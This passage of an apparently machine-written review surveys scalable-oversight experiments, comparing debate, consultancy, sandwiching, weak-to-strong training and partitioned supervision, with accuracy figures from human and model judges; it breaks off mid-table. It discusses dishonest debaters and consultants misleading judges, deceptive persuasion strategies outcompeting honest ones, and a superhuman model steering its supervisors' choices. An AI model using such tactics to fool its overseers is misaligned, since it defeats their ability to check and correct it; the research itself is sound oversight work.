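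In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. The difference was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, so the wording alone helped them slightly.

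Language models also served as judges. They scored 48 percent with no help, 54 percent with consultancy and 76 percent with debate, compared with 92.5 percent when they could read the story. Khan and colleagues express such results as the share of the gap that a method closes:

(accuracy with the method − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy with no help).

For debate this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63 percent.

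They also tested whether better persuaders would make judges less accurate. They made twenty debaters from four models and ran a tournament, giving each debater a chess-style rating based on how often it won. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher a debater's rating, the more often judges found the right answer, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. But in consultancy, practice at persuasion helped the consultants most when they were wrong, and judges' accuracy fell.

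This finding is encouraging, but it covers a narrow range of skill. Of the three debaters that human judges evaluated, the strongest had a rating of 141 and the weakest −60. By the rating formula, the strongest should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 76 percent

of its matches against the weakest. A superhuman persuader might win almost every time, and nothing in the data shows whether the trend would continue that far. Human judges were less accurate with the two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts. But they did about equally well with both, despite a large difference in rating, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

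A later study of model judges had a similar result and a similar limitation. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) developed debating strategies over twenty generations by keeping the winners and having a model write variations on them. In one test, a strategy's rating had a correlation of 0.892 with its judge's accuracy. That test used only ten questions, and it included a group of strategies deliberately kept bad, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. In one run, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Accuracy can therefore rise with persuasiveness even when honest-sounding strategies aren't the most successful.

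### Why the early failures did not last

The table sets the results side by side. Differences between rows mean little, because the studies used different questions and rules.

| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, extracts alone |
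| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | All of it, for 5 minutes | 72% | 75%, extracts alone |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly competitive debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 76% | 54%, consultancy |

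Michael and colleagues thought their debates had succeeded where the earlier ones failed because debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story for themselves. Later results cast doubt on the first two reasons. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found that judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. Human debaters may gain more from a long exchange than models do, but the earlier debates probably didn't fail mainly because they lacked a round of rebuttal.

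Access to the story is a better explanation. The early judges could look for the answer themselves and usually found it with the help of the extracts, so they needed the arguments less. The debaters' skill probably mattered too. Most of the later human debaters had competed for at least a year, and the results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo suggest that judges learn more from better debaters.

The studies also used different baselines. The first studies compared extracts plus arguments with extracts alone. Writers on both sides had chosen the extracts, so the baseline already contained much of what a debate provides. The later studies compared debate with a single advocate who was wrong half the time, which is easier to beat. When Khan and colleagues gave model judges only the debaters' quotations, the judges were more accurate than with quotations and arguments together, and when given only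 the arguments, they were less accurate. Parrish's team had found something similar with human judges. The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Judges benefit when two opponents compete to show them evidence, but there is little sign that they also benefit from the opponents' arguments.

This history is a problem for the rule that a method which fails at a small gap will also fail at a large one. Debate helped in Michael's study but not in Parrish's, even though the gap was larger in Michael's, where the judges could not search the story. A method can fail to improve on a baseline because people hardly need it. Debate failed in the GPT-4 experiment for a different reason, which was that the debaters were too weak to expose each other's lies. Within months, debate between more capable models did help. A failure is therefore good evidence about larger gaps only if the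 judges needed help and the debaters were good enough to provide it.

### What hiding a text leaves intact

The main objection to this design is that hiding a text takes information away from judges but leaves their reasoning intact, whereas a future AI will probably also reason and persuade better than its judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their result would carry over to gaps in reasoning or persuasion, and Khan and colleagues warn that future models may also surpass their judges in reasoning. In some of Khan and colleagues' tests, the judge was the same model as the debaters and could have answered as well as they could with access to the story.

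Human judges also still understand every sentence a debater quotes, and they know how people behave and how stories work. Once they see the decisive passage, they can usually tell why it matters. Someone supervising a superhuman AI might see the decisive fact and not recognise that it is decisive.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hiding anything. GPT-4 debated exam questions before a weaker model, Claude 2, which saw the same questions. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that its weak reasoning was the bottleneck, and hiding text does not create a gap in reasoning. They also found that models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to an exam question, whereas with a long story they could find quotes to support either side. They recommended QuALITY for future work partly for these reasons. That is sensible for developing a method,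 but choosing a task partly because debate works on it makes success there weaker evidence about debate in general than success on a randomly chosen task would be. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate on tasks with and without hidden text more systematically.

Fiction also removes the judge's prejudices. In 91 percent of Michael's debates, judges began with 45 to 55 percent confidence in each answer. People have firmer opinions about medicine or politics, which a debater can exploit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges who held prior beliefs. Its best method of combining several people's verdicts, a weighted vote, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but some of the group discussions suggested that wrong positions could be more persuasive than right ones.

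Judges answering questions about short stories also seem to share few mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts on a question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy with debate rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. Some of the gain may come from differences between the debates rather than between the judges, but voting helps this much only when most errors are not systematic. People have little reason to share a false belief about a story none of them has read. They may share many more errors about economics or physics.

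### Why a quotation is easier to judge than a physics argument

In the dispute about the alien ship, the honest side claimed that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can't check this without reading the whole story, but the opponent could disprove it with a single quotation if it were false. If the opponent has a strong incentive to produce one and doesn't, the claim is probably true. The judge only has to trust the program that checks quotations against the text, which it can do without understanding them.

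Judges have no such shortcut in physics. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the water level in a pond rises or falls when someone in a boat throws an iron anchor overboard. One says that the water rises because the anchor now takes up space in it. The other says that the water falls because the anchor displaced its own weight of water while it was in the boat but displaces only its own volume on the bottom. The second debater is right, but there is no sentence a program could highlight that settles the question, so the judge has to follow the reasoning.

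In longer arguments, the opponent may not find the mistake either, as happened in the physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano. Michael and colleagues did not see this as a significant problem in their own debates. They point out that the physics debates used deliberately tricky questions, had no evidence to quote, and had no judge who could ask questions.

Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail even on stories if nobody verified the quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. In 26 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use simulators or experimental data in place of verified quotations. A bucket and a toy boat would be enough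 to test the anchor question. But an experiment takes longer than a text search, and someone has to agree that it tests the disputed claim. Genuine evidence can also mislead. Dishonest consultants often quoted the story accurately but left out the passages that would have exposed them.

### The case for hidden text

Still, much of what an AI knows and its supervisor doesn't may be information of this kind. Michael and colleagues note that language models draw on far more text than any person could read, and argue that hiding a story from the judge imitates a debate between systems that know much more than the judge does. For example, an AI that has read all of a company's emails may know who approved a payment, while its supervisor could understand any of the emails but could never read them all. In such a case, hiding a story reproduces the real problem on a small scale, and it is realistic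 that the experiment leaves the judge's ability to reason intact.

The average human debate revealed 3.5 percent of the story, or about 1,000 characters, which helps this argument because the judges saw so little of the text. But quoting the same amount from an archive a thousand times as long would reveal only 0.0035 percent. A dishonest debater would have many more misleading passages to choose from, and the honest one would have to find the passage that refutes them. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether their results would hold with evidence much longer than a short story.

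The argument also covers only knowledge that an AI can point to, not patterns it has learned from many examples. Michael and colleagues doubt that debaters could always justify such knowledge briefly, and Khan and colleagues add that models may store knowledge in a form that no tool can easily cite or verify. Researchers could study such patterns by hiding ten thousand short medical records instead of a story and asking a question whose answer depends on a pattern across all of them. The judge could still check any record a debater quoted, but no single record would settle the dispute.

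## Experiments with real differences in expertise

A judge can read an unfamiliar story in twenty minutes but would need years to learn as much organic chemistry as a chemist. Experiments that rely on real differences in expertise are closer to what Cotra proposed in 2021 than experiments that hide a text from the judge. They are also harder to keep running, because models can overtake the experts, whereas researchers can hide a new text at any time.

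### Exam questions and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching in 2022 by giving people two kinds of four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The others came from QuALITY, the source of the stories in the hidden-text debates, and people had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Only MMLU tests a difference in expertise, because almost any educated reader could answer the questions about the stories given enough time.

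The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to hold helpful conversations. People could ask it anything, and they could press a reset button to erase its record of the conversation.

A data-labelling company supplied five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Without help, one person in each group beat the model, scoring 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY. The researchers excluded these two people, so the human results come from four people per task. The weighted votes in the table combine the four people's answers and give more weight to confident ones.

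| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, the participants and the model were equally accurate on their own, but together they scored 18 points higher. With the model's help, the average participant closed about 55 percent of the gap between the unaided and expert scores on MMLU, and about 63 percent on QuALITY. These percentages are rough, partly because the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

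Participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. One question concerned a deed that limited how buyers could divide farmland. The participant asked the model to define the legal terms among the options and say which of them fitted such a restriction, then reset the conversation and asked the whole question. Both times the model chose "negative covenant", which was correct. Someone who knew no property law could see that the answer fitted the definitions, although the definitions came from the same model. With the stories, participants asked for quotations and searched the text to check whether they were real.

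### Confident mistakes

Participants were less good at knowing when they had succeeded. On MMLU, the group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, on 84 of the 100 questions. About 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, which is about three quarters of the group's 22 mistakes. The combined answer comes from multiplying the probabilities that the participants gave to each option. This makes sense if their errors are independent, but all four had questioned the same model, so its mistakes could mislead them all in the same direction.

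One published conversation shows how a careful participant went wrong. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant first asked about the experiment in general. After resetting the model, they asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and after another reset they asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The model answered no both times, naming democratic leadership in one answer and "participative" leadership in the other. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

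The model's two answers contradicted each other, with one ranking laissez-faire leadership last and the other authoritarian leadership. But both rejected the correct option, and the participant didn't know about the experiment that would have cast doubt on this. Cotra's tactic of distrusting whatever changes between answers exposes guesses, but not an error the model makes every time. This weakness should also apply to superhuman AI, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

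### What the experiment left out

Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that conversation would be enough to supervise more capable systems. Their experiment differed from Cotra's design mainly in that nobody trained the model, so a participant's mistake led to only one wrong answer. In the full design, participants' verdicts would become training data, and the model would learn to repeat the claims that had fooled them. The experiment can't show how quickly such errors would build up, or whether better training would have made the model reliable enough to need less questioning.

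The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could see which tactics worked. Supervisors of a superhuman AI would have no such feedback. Participants seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But that comparison would miss anything they learned in the first few questions. Bowman and colleagues planned to let people practise on a different task in future, so that they would have to decide for themselves when a method was good enough.

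The assistant's training made it helpful rather than deceptive, and it was sometimes so deferential that it went along with participants' misunderstandings. The gains therefore show that people can benefit from a source that is often wrong, but not that they can benefit from one that is trying to mislead them.

### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

A sandwiching test is easier to interpret if researchers have measured how both experts and non-experts do on its questions. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published a set of such questions called GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with more than half an hour per question and unrestricted web access.

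According to Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of AI benchmarks, the specialists were right 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent after discounting identified mistakes. The outsiders were right 34 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the outsiders knew about 12 percent of the answers and the specialists about 53 percent.

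A score of 65 percent looks low for people working in their own field. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post about how the team checked the questions, explains that a second specialist reaching the same answer is evidence that the question has a single correct answer. On that test alone, up to 35 percent of the questions could contain mistakes. But the post adds that specialists in the same subfield can know different things, so some of the failures must be specialists' mistakes on good questions.

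### What the outsiders lacked

The outsiders could search the web, so they did not simply lack facts. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes them as doctoral candidates in other fields and argues that the questions measure how well a system retrieves information that search engines don't find. That may partly explain why the outsiders did worse, but someone who has never studied chemistry may also find the right page and not realise that it answers the question, or not know which of two rules applies.

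Non-specialists could probably learn most of what they lack through years of study. A doctoral candidate in physics who fails a chemistry question might be one of the specialists on a physics question, with the same general ability to reason. The gap is therefore mainly one of knowledge. Researchers could check this by showing non-specialists a specialist's full solution and seeing where they stop following it, or by testing students before and after the relevant courses.

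In practice the distinction is less sharp. A supervisor who has an hour to reach a verdict doesn't have time to get a degree first, so during that hour she can't make some of the inferences that the chemist makes. If a method still lets her judge the chemist's answer, it has compensated for a real lack of ability, even if years of study could have fixed it. That is better evidence about superhuman AI than success in an experiment that hides a story from the supervisor, though it still comes from a subject that people have learned to teach each other.

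### When the models passed the experts

GPQA gave researchers a measured gap for less than a year. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o1 had beaten human experts on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says that the company recruited people with doctorates for the comparison, and cautions that the result does not mean o1 is more capable than someone with a doctorate. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reports that the experts scored just under 70 percent and o1 scored 78 percent overall and 93 percent in physics.

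As of 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page, with 95.45 percent. Vals AI had stopped testing new models on these questions because scores had reached their ceiling.

Comparisons with human experts often use the wrong number. Artificial Analysis lists 65 percent as the expert score on Diamond, but that figure is for the full set of 448 questions. LabIndex, an index of AI benchmarks, gives 81.3 percent for the original specialists on Diamond. Other specialists would probably score lower, because the original specialists' answers helped determine which questions were sound. OpenAI's recruits did score lower. The best models score higher than all of these figures.

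An answer key can remain useful for a while after models outperform experts, because the person who wrote a question may know its answer when most colleagues don't. But keys also contain errors. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8 percent of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that scores 95.45 percent differs from the key on only about nine. Specialists who are right less often than the model can't settle those nine just by giving their opinion, though they might settle some by spending a week on each.

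The best models also now make too few mistakes to test whether non-experts can catch them. Someone who copies the best model's answers scores about 95 percent without supervising anything. Researchers can use an older model that makes more mistakes, but then they learn about supervising a system that few people still use. They can also assign a current model to defend wrong answers, as in debate. This keeps the supervision hard, but researchers can score it only on questions that people have already solved.

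Cotra's first substitute for the missing experts was to compare models trained by laypeople with models trained by experts, when both groups have help from an assistant. If the models behave differently, the assistance has not yet made up for the laypeople's lack of expertise. Similar behaviour is harder to interpret, because the groups will also agree if they both accept whatever the assistant tells them, including its errors. Researchers could plant errors in the assistant's advice and see whether both groups catch them equally often, but this requires someone who can write errors that a superhuman system might plausibly make.

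Her other substitute is hindsight, which doesn't require an expert. Instead of using GPQA's questions, which have fixed answers, researchers could ask which of two proposed compounds will work better in a laboratory test next month. People would judge the model's prediction now, and the test result would later show whether it was correct. If a model trained on the test results did much better than one trained on people's judgments, then training on the judgments would have failed to elicit more accurate predictions that the model could have learned to give. This method works only for questions with prompt and measurable results.

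### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), the 68 judges had views about COVID-19, the subject of the claims they assessed. Half held mainstream beliefs and half were sceptical. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The correct verdicts came from an existing dataset in which experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

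OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the arguments and had relevant sources to cite, so the judges faced an information gap as well as a knowledge gap. Two copies of the model argued against each other for three rounds in debate, while a single copy defended a randomly chosen side in consultancy. Each method had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
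|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate itself helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct initial answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for sceptical judges.

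Rahman and colleagues also measured how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Debate therefore made their confidence more informative, but only slightly better than always saying 50 percent.

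The experiment was a fairly mild test of prior beliefs, because the sceptics started only two to four points behind the others in accuracy. Their general view of the pandemic therefore had little effect on whether they judged these claims correctly. Systematic error would be more dangerous where a shared belief leads most judges to start with the wrong answer.

### Clients who can't write the specification

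Wentworth's business owner had trouble telling the lawyer what she wanted, a problem that multiple-choice questions leave out. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for it. The paper's system divides the project into a tree of small topics and asks the client to choose or rank options on each. The client may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system revises the remaining topics as it goes, then writes the specification. The score is the share of the client's intended requirements that the specification meets.

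With GPT-5 writing the document, the score was 0.503 after ordinary conversation and 0.670 with the tree. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 0.359 to 0.554, the 54 percent improvement reported in the abstract. But Gemini scored 0.464 when it wrote the document without talking to the client, and the tree improved on that score by only 19 percent.

In 37 test cases, a language model played the non-expert client and was given the intended requirements. A real client may not recognise a requirement she has never thought of. Another language model scored these tests. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert for ten cases, and the scores again rose as the client answered more questions. That is encouraging, but results from one person are very little evidence about how people in general would do.

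They also trained a model on feedback from the supervisor, which Bowman's team had not done. The supervisor was again simulated. When they rewarded the model for asking fewer questions that the client didn't care about, its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When they added rewards from an evaluator who knew the intended requirements, it reached 0.559. Most of the improvement therefore came with help that a client working alone would not have.

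In this system, the model also chooses the options, and the client can only pick among them. That does little harm if the model is trying to help, but a superhuman model with its own goals could advance them considerably by deciding what to ask. A client with a good specification also still doesn't know whether the finished program follows it, a problem Zhou and colleagues leave for later work.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

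All these experiments need an answer key or an evaluator who can recognize the right result. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses problems where no one person can recognize it, because each specialist knows only one field. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Researchers can estimate an AI's accuracy from such exclusions alone.

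Suppose each case has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every case, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. Among the cases where the specialist says no, let q be the share in which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

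When a question has four possible answers, a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the one the specialist excluded. An AI that avoids the excluded answer 90 percent of the time, and so picks it 10 percent of the time, is therefore probably wrong in about 30 percent of cases. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent.

Exclusions are much less informative than full answers. With four options and 70 percent accuracy, matching the precision of 100 full answers takes about 386 exclusions. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it takes about 7,100.

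On existing benchmarks, the arithmetic gives average estimates close to the model's score on the full key. On a set of medical exam questions, the estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 92.67 percent over three runs, and the full-key score was 92.66 percent. On GPQA, the estimates from 120 exclusions averaged 59.17 percent, and the full-key score was 59.52 percent, though individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

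However, no cardiologist took part. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from answer keys, so they tested the formula but not the specialists. Specialists' mistakes could matter a great deal because the formula magnifies them. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time on questions with four options, and 5 percent of the exclusions wrongly rule out the correct answer, the formula estimates the AI's accuracy at only 77 percent. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling unreliable exclusions, but using those methods requires some idea of how often and how the specialists err.

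This design puts supervisors in a position that people may really face. They are as good as anyone in their own fields but can't check the whole answer, because the AI knows all the fields at once. But the design assumes that the AI is no better than the cardiologist at cardiology. Once it is better, she may rule out heart disease that only the AI has noticed, and the formula will count the AI's correct diagnosis as a mistake.

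## Experiments in which weaker models stand in for people

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow. Researchers usually need several weeks to set one up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. Most methods also need many revisions before they work. In 2022 some researchers proposed artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert. Once the basic setup works, researchers can try a new method in a few hours.

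Using models in place of people also lets researchers choose the size of the gap. They can pair almost any judge with almost any debater, test many gaps, and repeat the test later with the same pair, as long as the judge is capable enough to make a real attempt at its role. In experiments with human participants, the gap depends on which people and models are available, and it changes each time a developer releases a better model.

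Using a weak model adds a step to the comparison, because the model stands in for a human non-expert, who in turn stands in for humanity. A finding about weak and strong models may not hold for people supervising today's models, and even if it does, it may not hold for people supervising superhuman AI.

The weak model also has no natural reason to distrust the strong one. If both are helpful assistants that differ only in ability, the weak one does best by copying the strong one's answer, so the experiment doesn't test supervision. Researchers therefore have to create a conflict. In debate, they assign one side the wrong answer. In a chess version, a weak player could take advice from a strong program that occasionally recommends a losing move. Neither design includes the business owner's problem of making her lawyer understand what she wants. To include it, researchers would have to give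 the weak model a goal hidden from the strong model and check whether the strong model ends up serving that goal.

It is also unclear how weak the stand-in should be. A capable model trained without any material from one field that people know well might resemble human supervisors more closely than a generally weak model would.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In the best-known experiment with weak models as supervisors, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained strong models on the answers of weak ones, with no conversation between them, and tested whether the strong models outperformed their weak supervisors. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

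The experiment has three steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers to a task, which makes it a mediocre teacher, and have it answer new questions. They then train a large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

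(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each word stands for that model's accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover nothing.

There is good reason to expect some recovery, because a large model trained on enormous amounts of text may already be able to do the task, such as telling whether a film review is favourable. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which of the model's abilities the task calls for, and they can do that even if some of them are wrong. Sandwiching also relies on imperfect supervision being enough to draw out abilities the model already has.

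On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. It typically recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even against the teacher's. Other changes helped with chess puzzles, but no single change helped everywhere. Results were particularly poor when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the three kinds of task, that one is the closest to how developers train their systems, so Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

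The share of the gap recovered can also make the remaining errors look smaller than they are. Suppose the teacher is right 90 percent of the time, and the student would be right 99.9 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that recovers 80 percent of this gap is right 97.9 percent of the time, but it makes about 21 times as many mistakes as it would have with correct labels.

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and humans supervising a superhuman model, and both probably make their results too optimistic. One is that a superhuman model will know people very well. It will have read countless examples of what people believe, including their false beliefs, so it may predict a human supervisor's verdict as easily as it finds the truth, and training would reward both nearly equally. The strong models in the experiments had much less reason to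 learn how a small model goes wrong, so its errors are harder for them to copy and they are more likely to rely on what they know.

The other difference is that the strong model was trained on text full of people performing these tasks well. No text shows people performing at a superhuman level. A future model may have picked up such abilities without seeing them put into words, and a few imperfect labels may not be enough to bring them out.

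Using real people as weak teachers would reduce the first problem. Burns and colleagues suggest that third graders, who are eight or nine, could supply the labels. Children make human mistakes, and adults know the right answers. The second problem would remain, because the internet also contains many correct answers by adults to third-grade questions.

Later theory suggests that researchers would also have to measure how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, so that answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The student also must not train on the teacher's labels for so long that it learns their mistakes. The confident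 errors in Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggest that human teachers who rely on an AI's help could be poorly calibrated.

### Debates with and without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped model judges that had not seen the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate would still help judges that had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The team drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million model calls.

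In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters, whose only advantage was that they were more capable. The ninth added pictures, which everyone could see. Questions from GPQA, the specialist science exam, appeared both with a hidden article that explained the answer and without one. This allows a comparison between an information gap and an ability gap on the same kind of question, which is hard to arrange with people.

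Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat. A better comparison is with a judge who answers the question alone. Against that baseline, debate helped when an article was hidden from the judge, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all, even when the judge was reasonably capable but weaker than the debaters.

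These results are a reason not to treat success with hidden text as evidence about gaps in reasoning. They may also partly reflect how the stand-in models were trained. Developers train and select models largely for answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to them. People have listened to arguments all their lives. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, training the judges on debates should fix it, and people should judge debates better than models with similar knowledge. If neither happens, the problem more likely lies with debate itself.

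Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger party choose its own answer, as a real AI would. Judges believed a lone consultant equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued back, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one. This result depends more on having someone with a reason to object than on what the judge knows, so it is more likely to carry over to people.

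### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps without hidden information. One strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker judge saw everything and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it rejected, so the baseline was harder to beat than ordinary consultancy.

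Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. This penalises judges who approve everything. If 70 percent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 41 percent.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
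|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the first gained clearly from the critic. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Researchers could therefore use a proxy gap that matches the target gap in size and still reach the wrong conclusion about whether a method works.

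Elasky and colleagues found two other factors that did distinguish the three pairs that gained from the two that did not. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without testing them. With gpt-oss, the weak judge often stopped checking for itself when it had a critic. It had done some checking of its own in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

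This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by comparing five pairs, and they call it a hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would have been enough. To find out, researchers could give a careless judge an excellent critic, or tell the same judge to test one claim before giving a verdict.

When people supervise a superhuman AI, the two conditions are in tension. A more capable critic is more certain to be better than a person at finding flaws, but its objections may be harder for people to check, leaving them little choice but to take its word. In programming, a critic can avoid this by naming an input on which the program fails, because even a judge who could never have found that input can trace what the program does with it. Almost all of the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's first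 message, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt, as one would expect if the judge needed something to check more than it needed a debate.

### People and models before the same kind of debate

None of these experiments shows whether people would have behaved like the weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues gathered evidence on this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and the synthesis of mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

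| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −28% |
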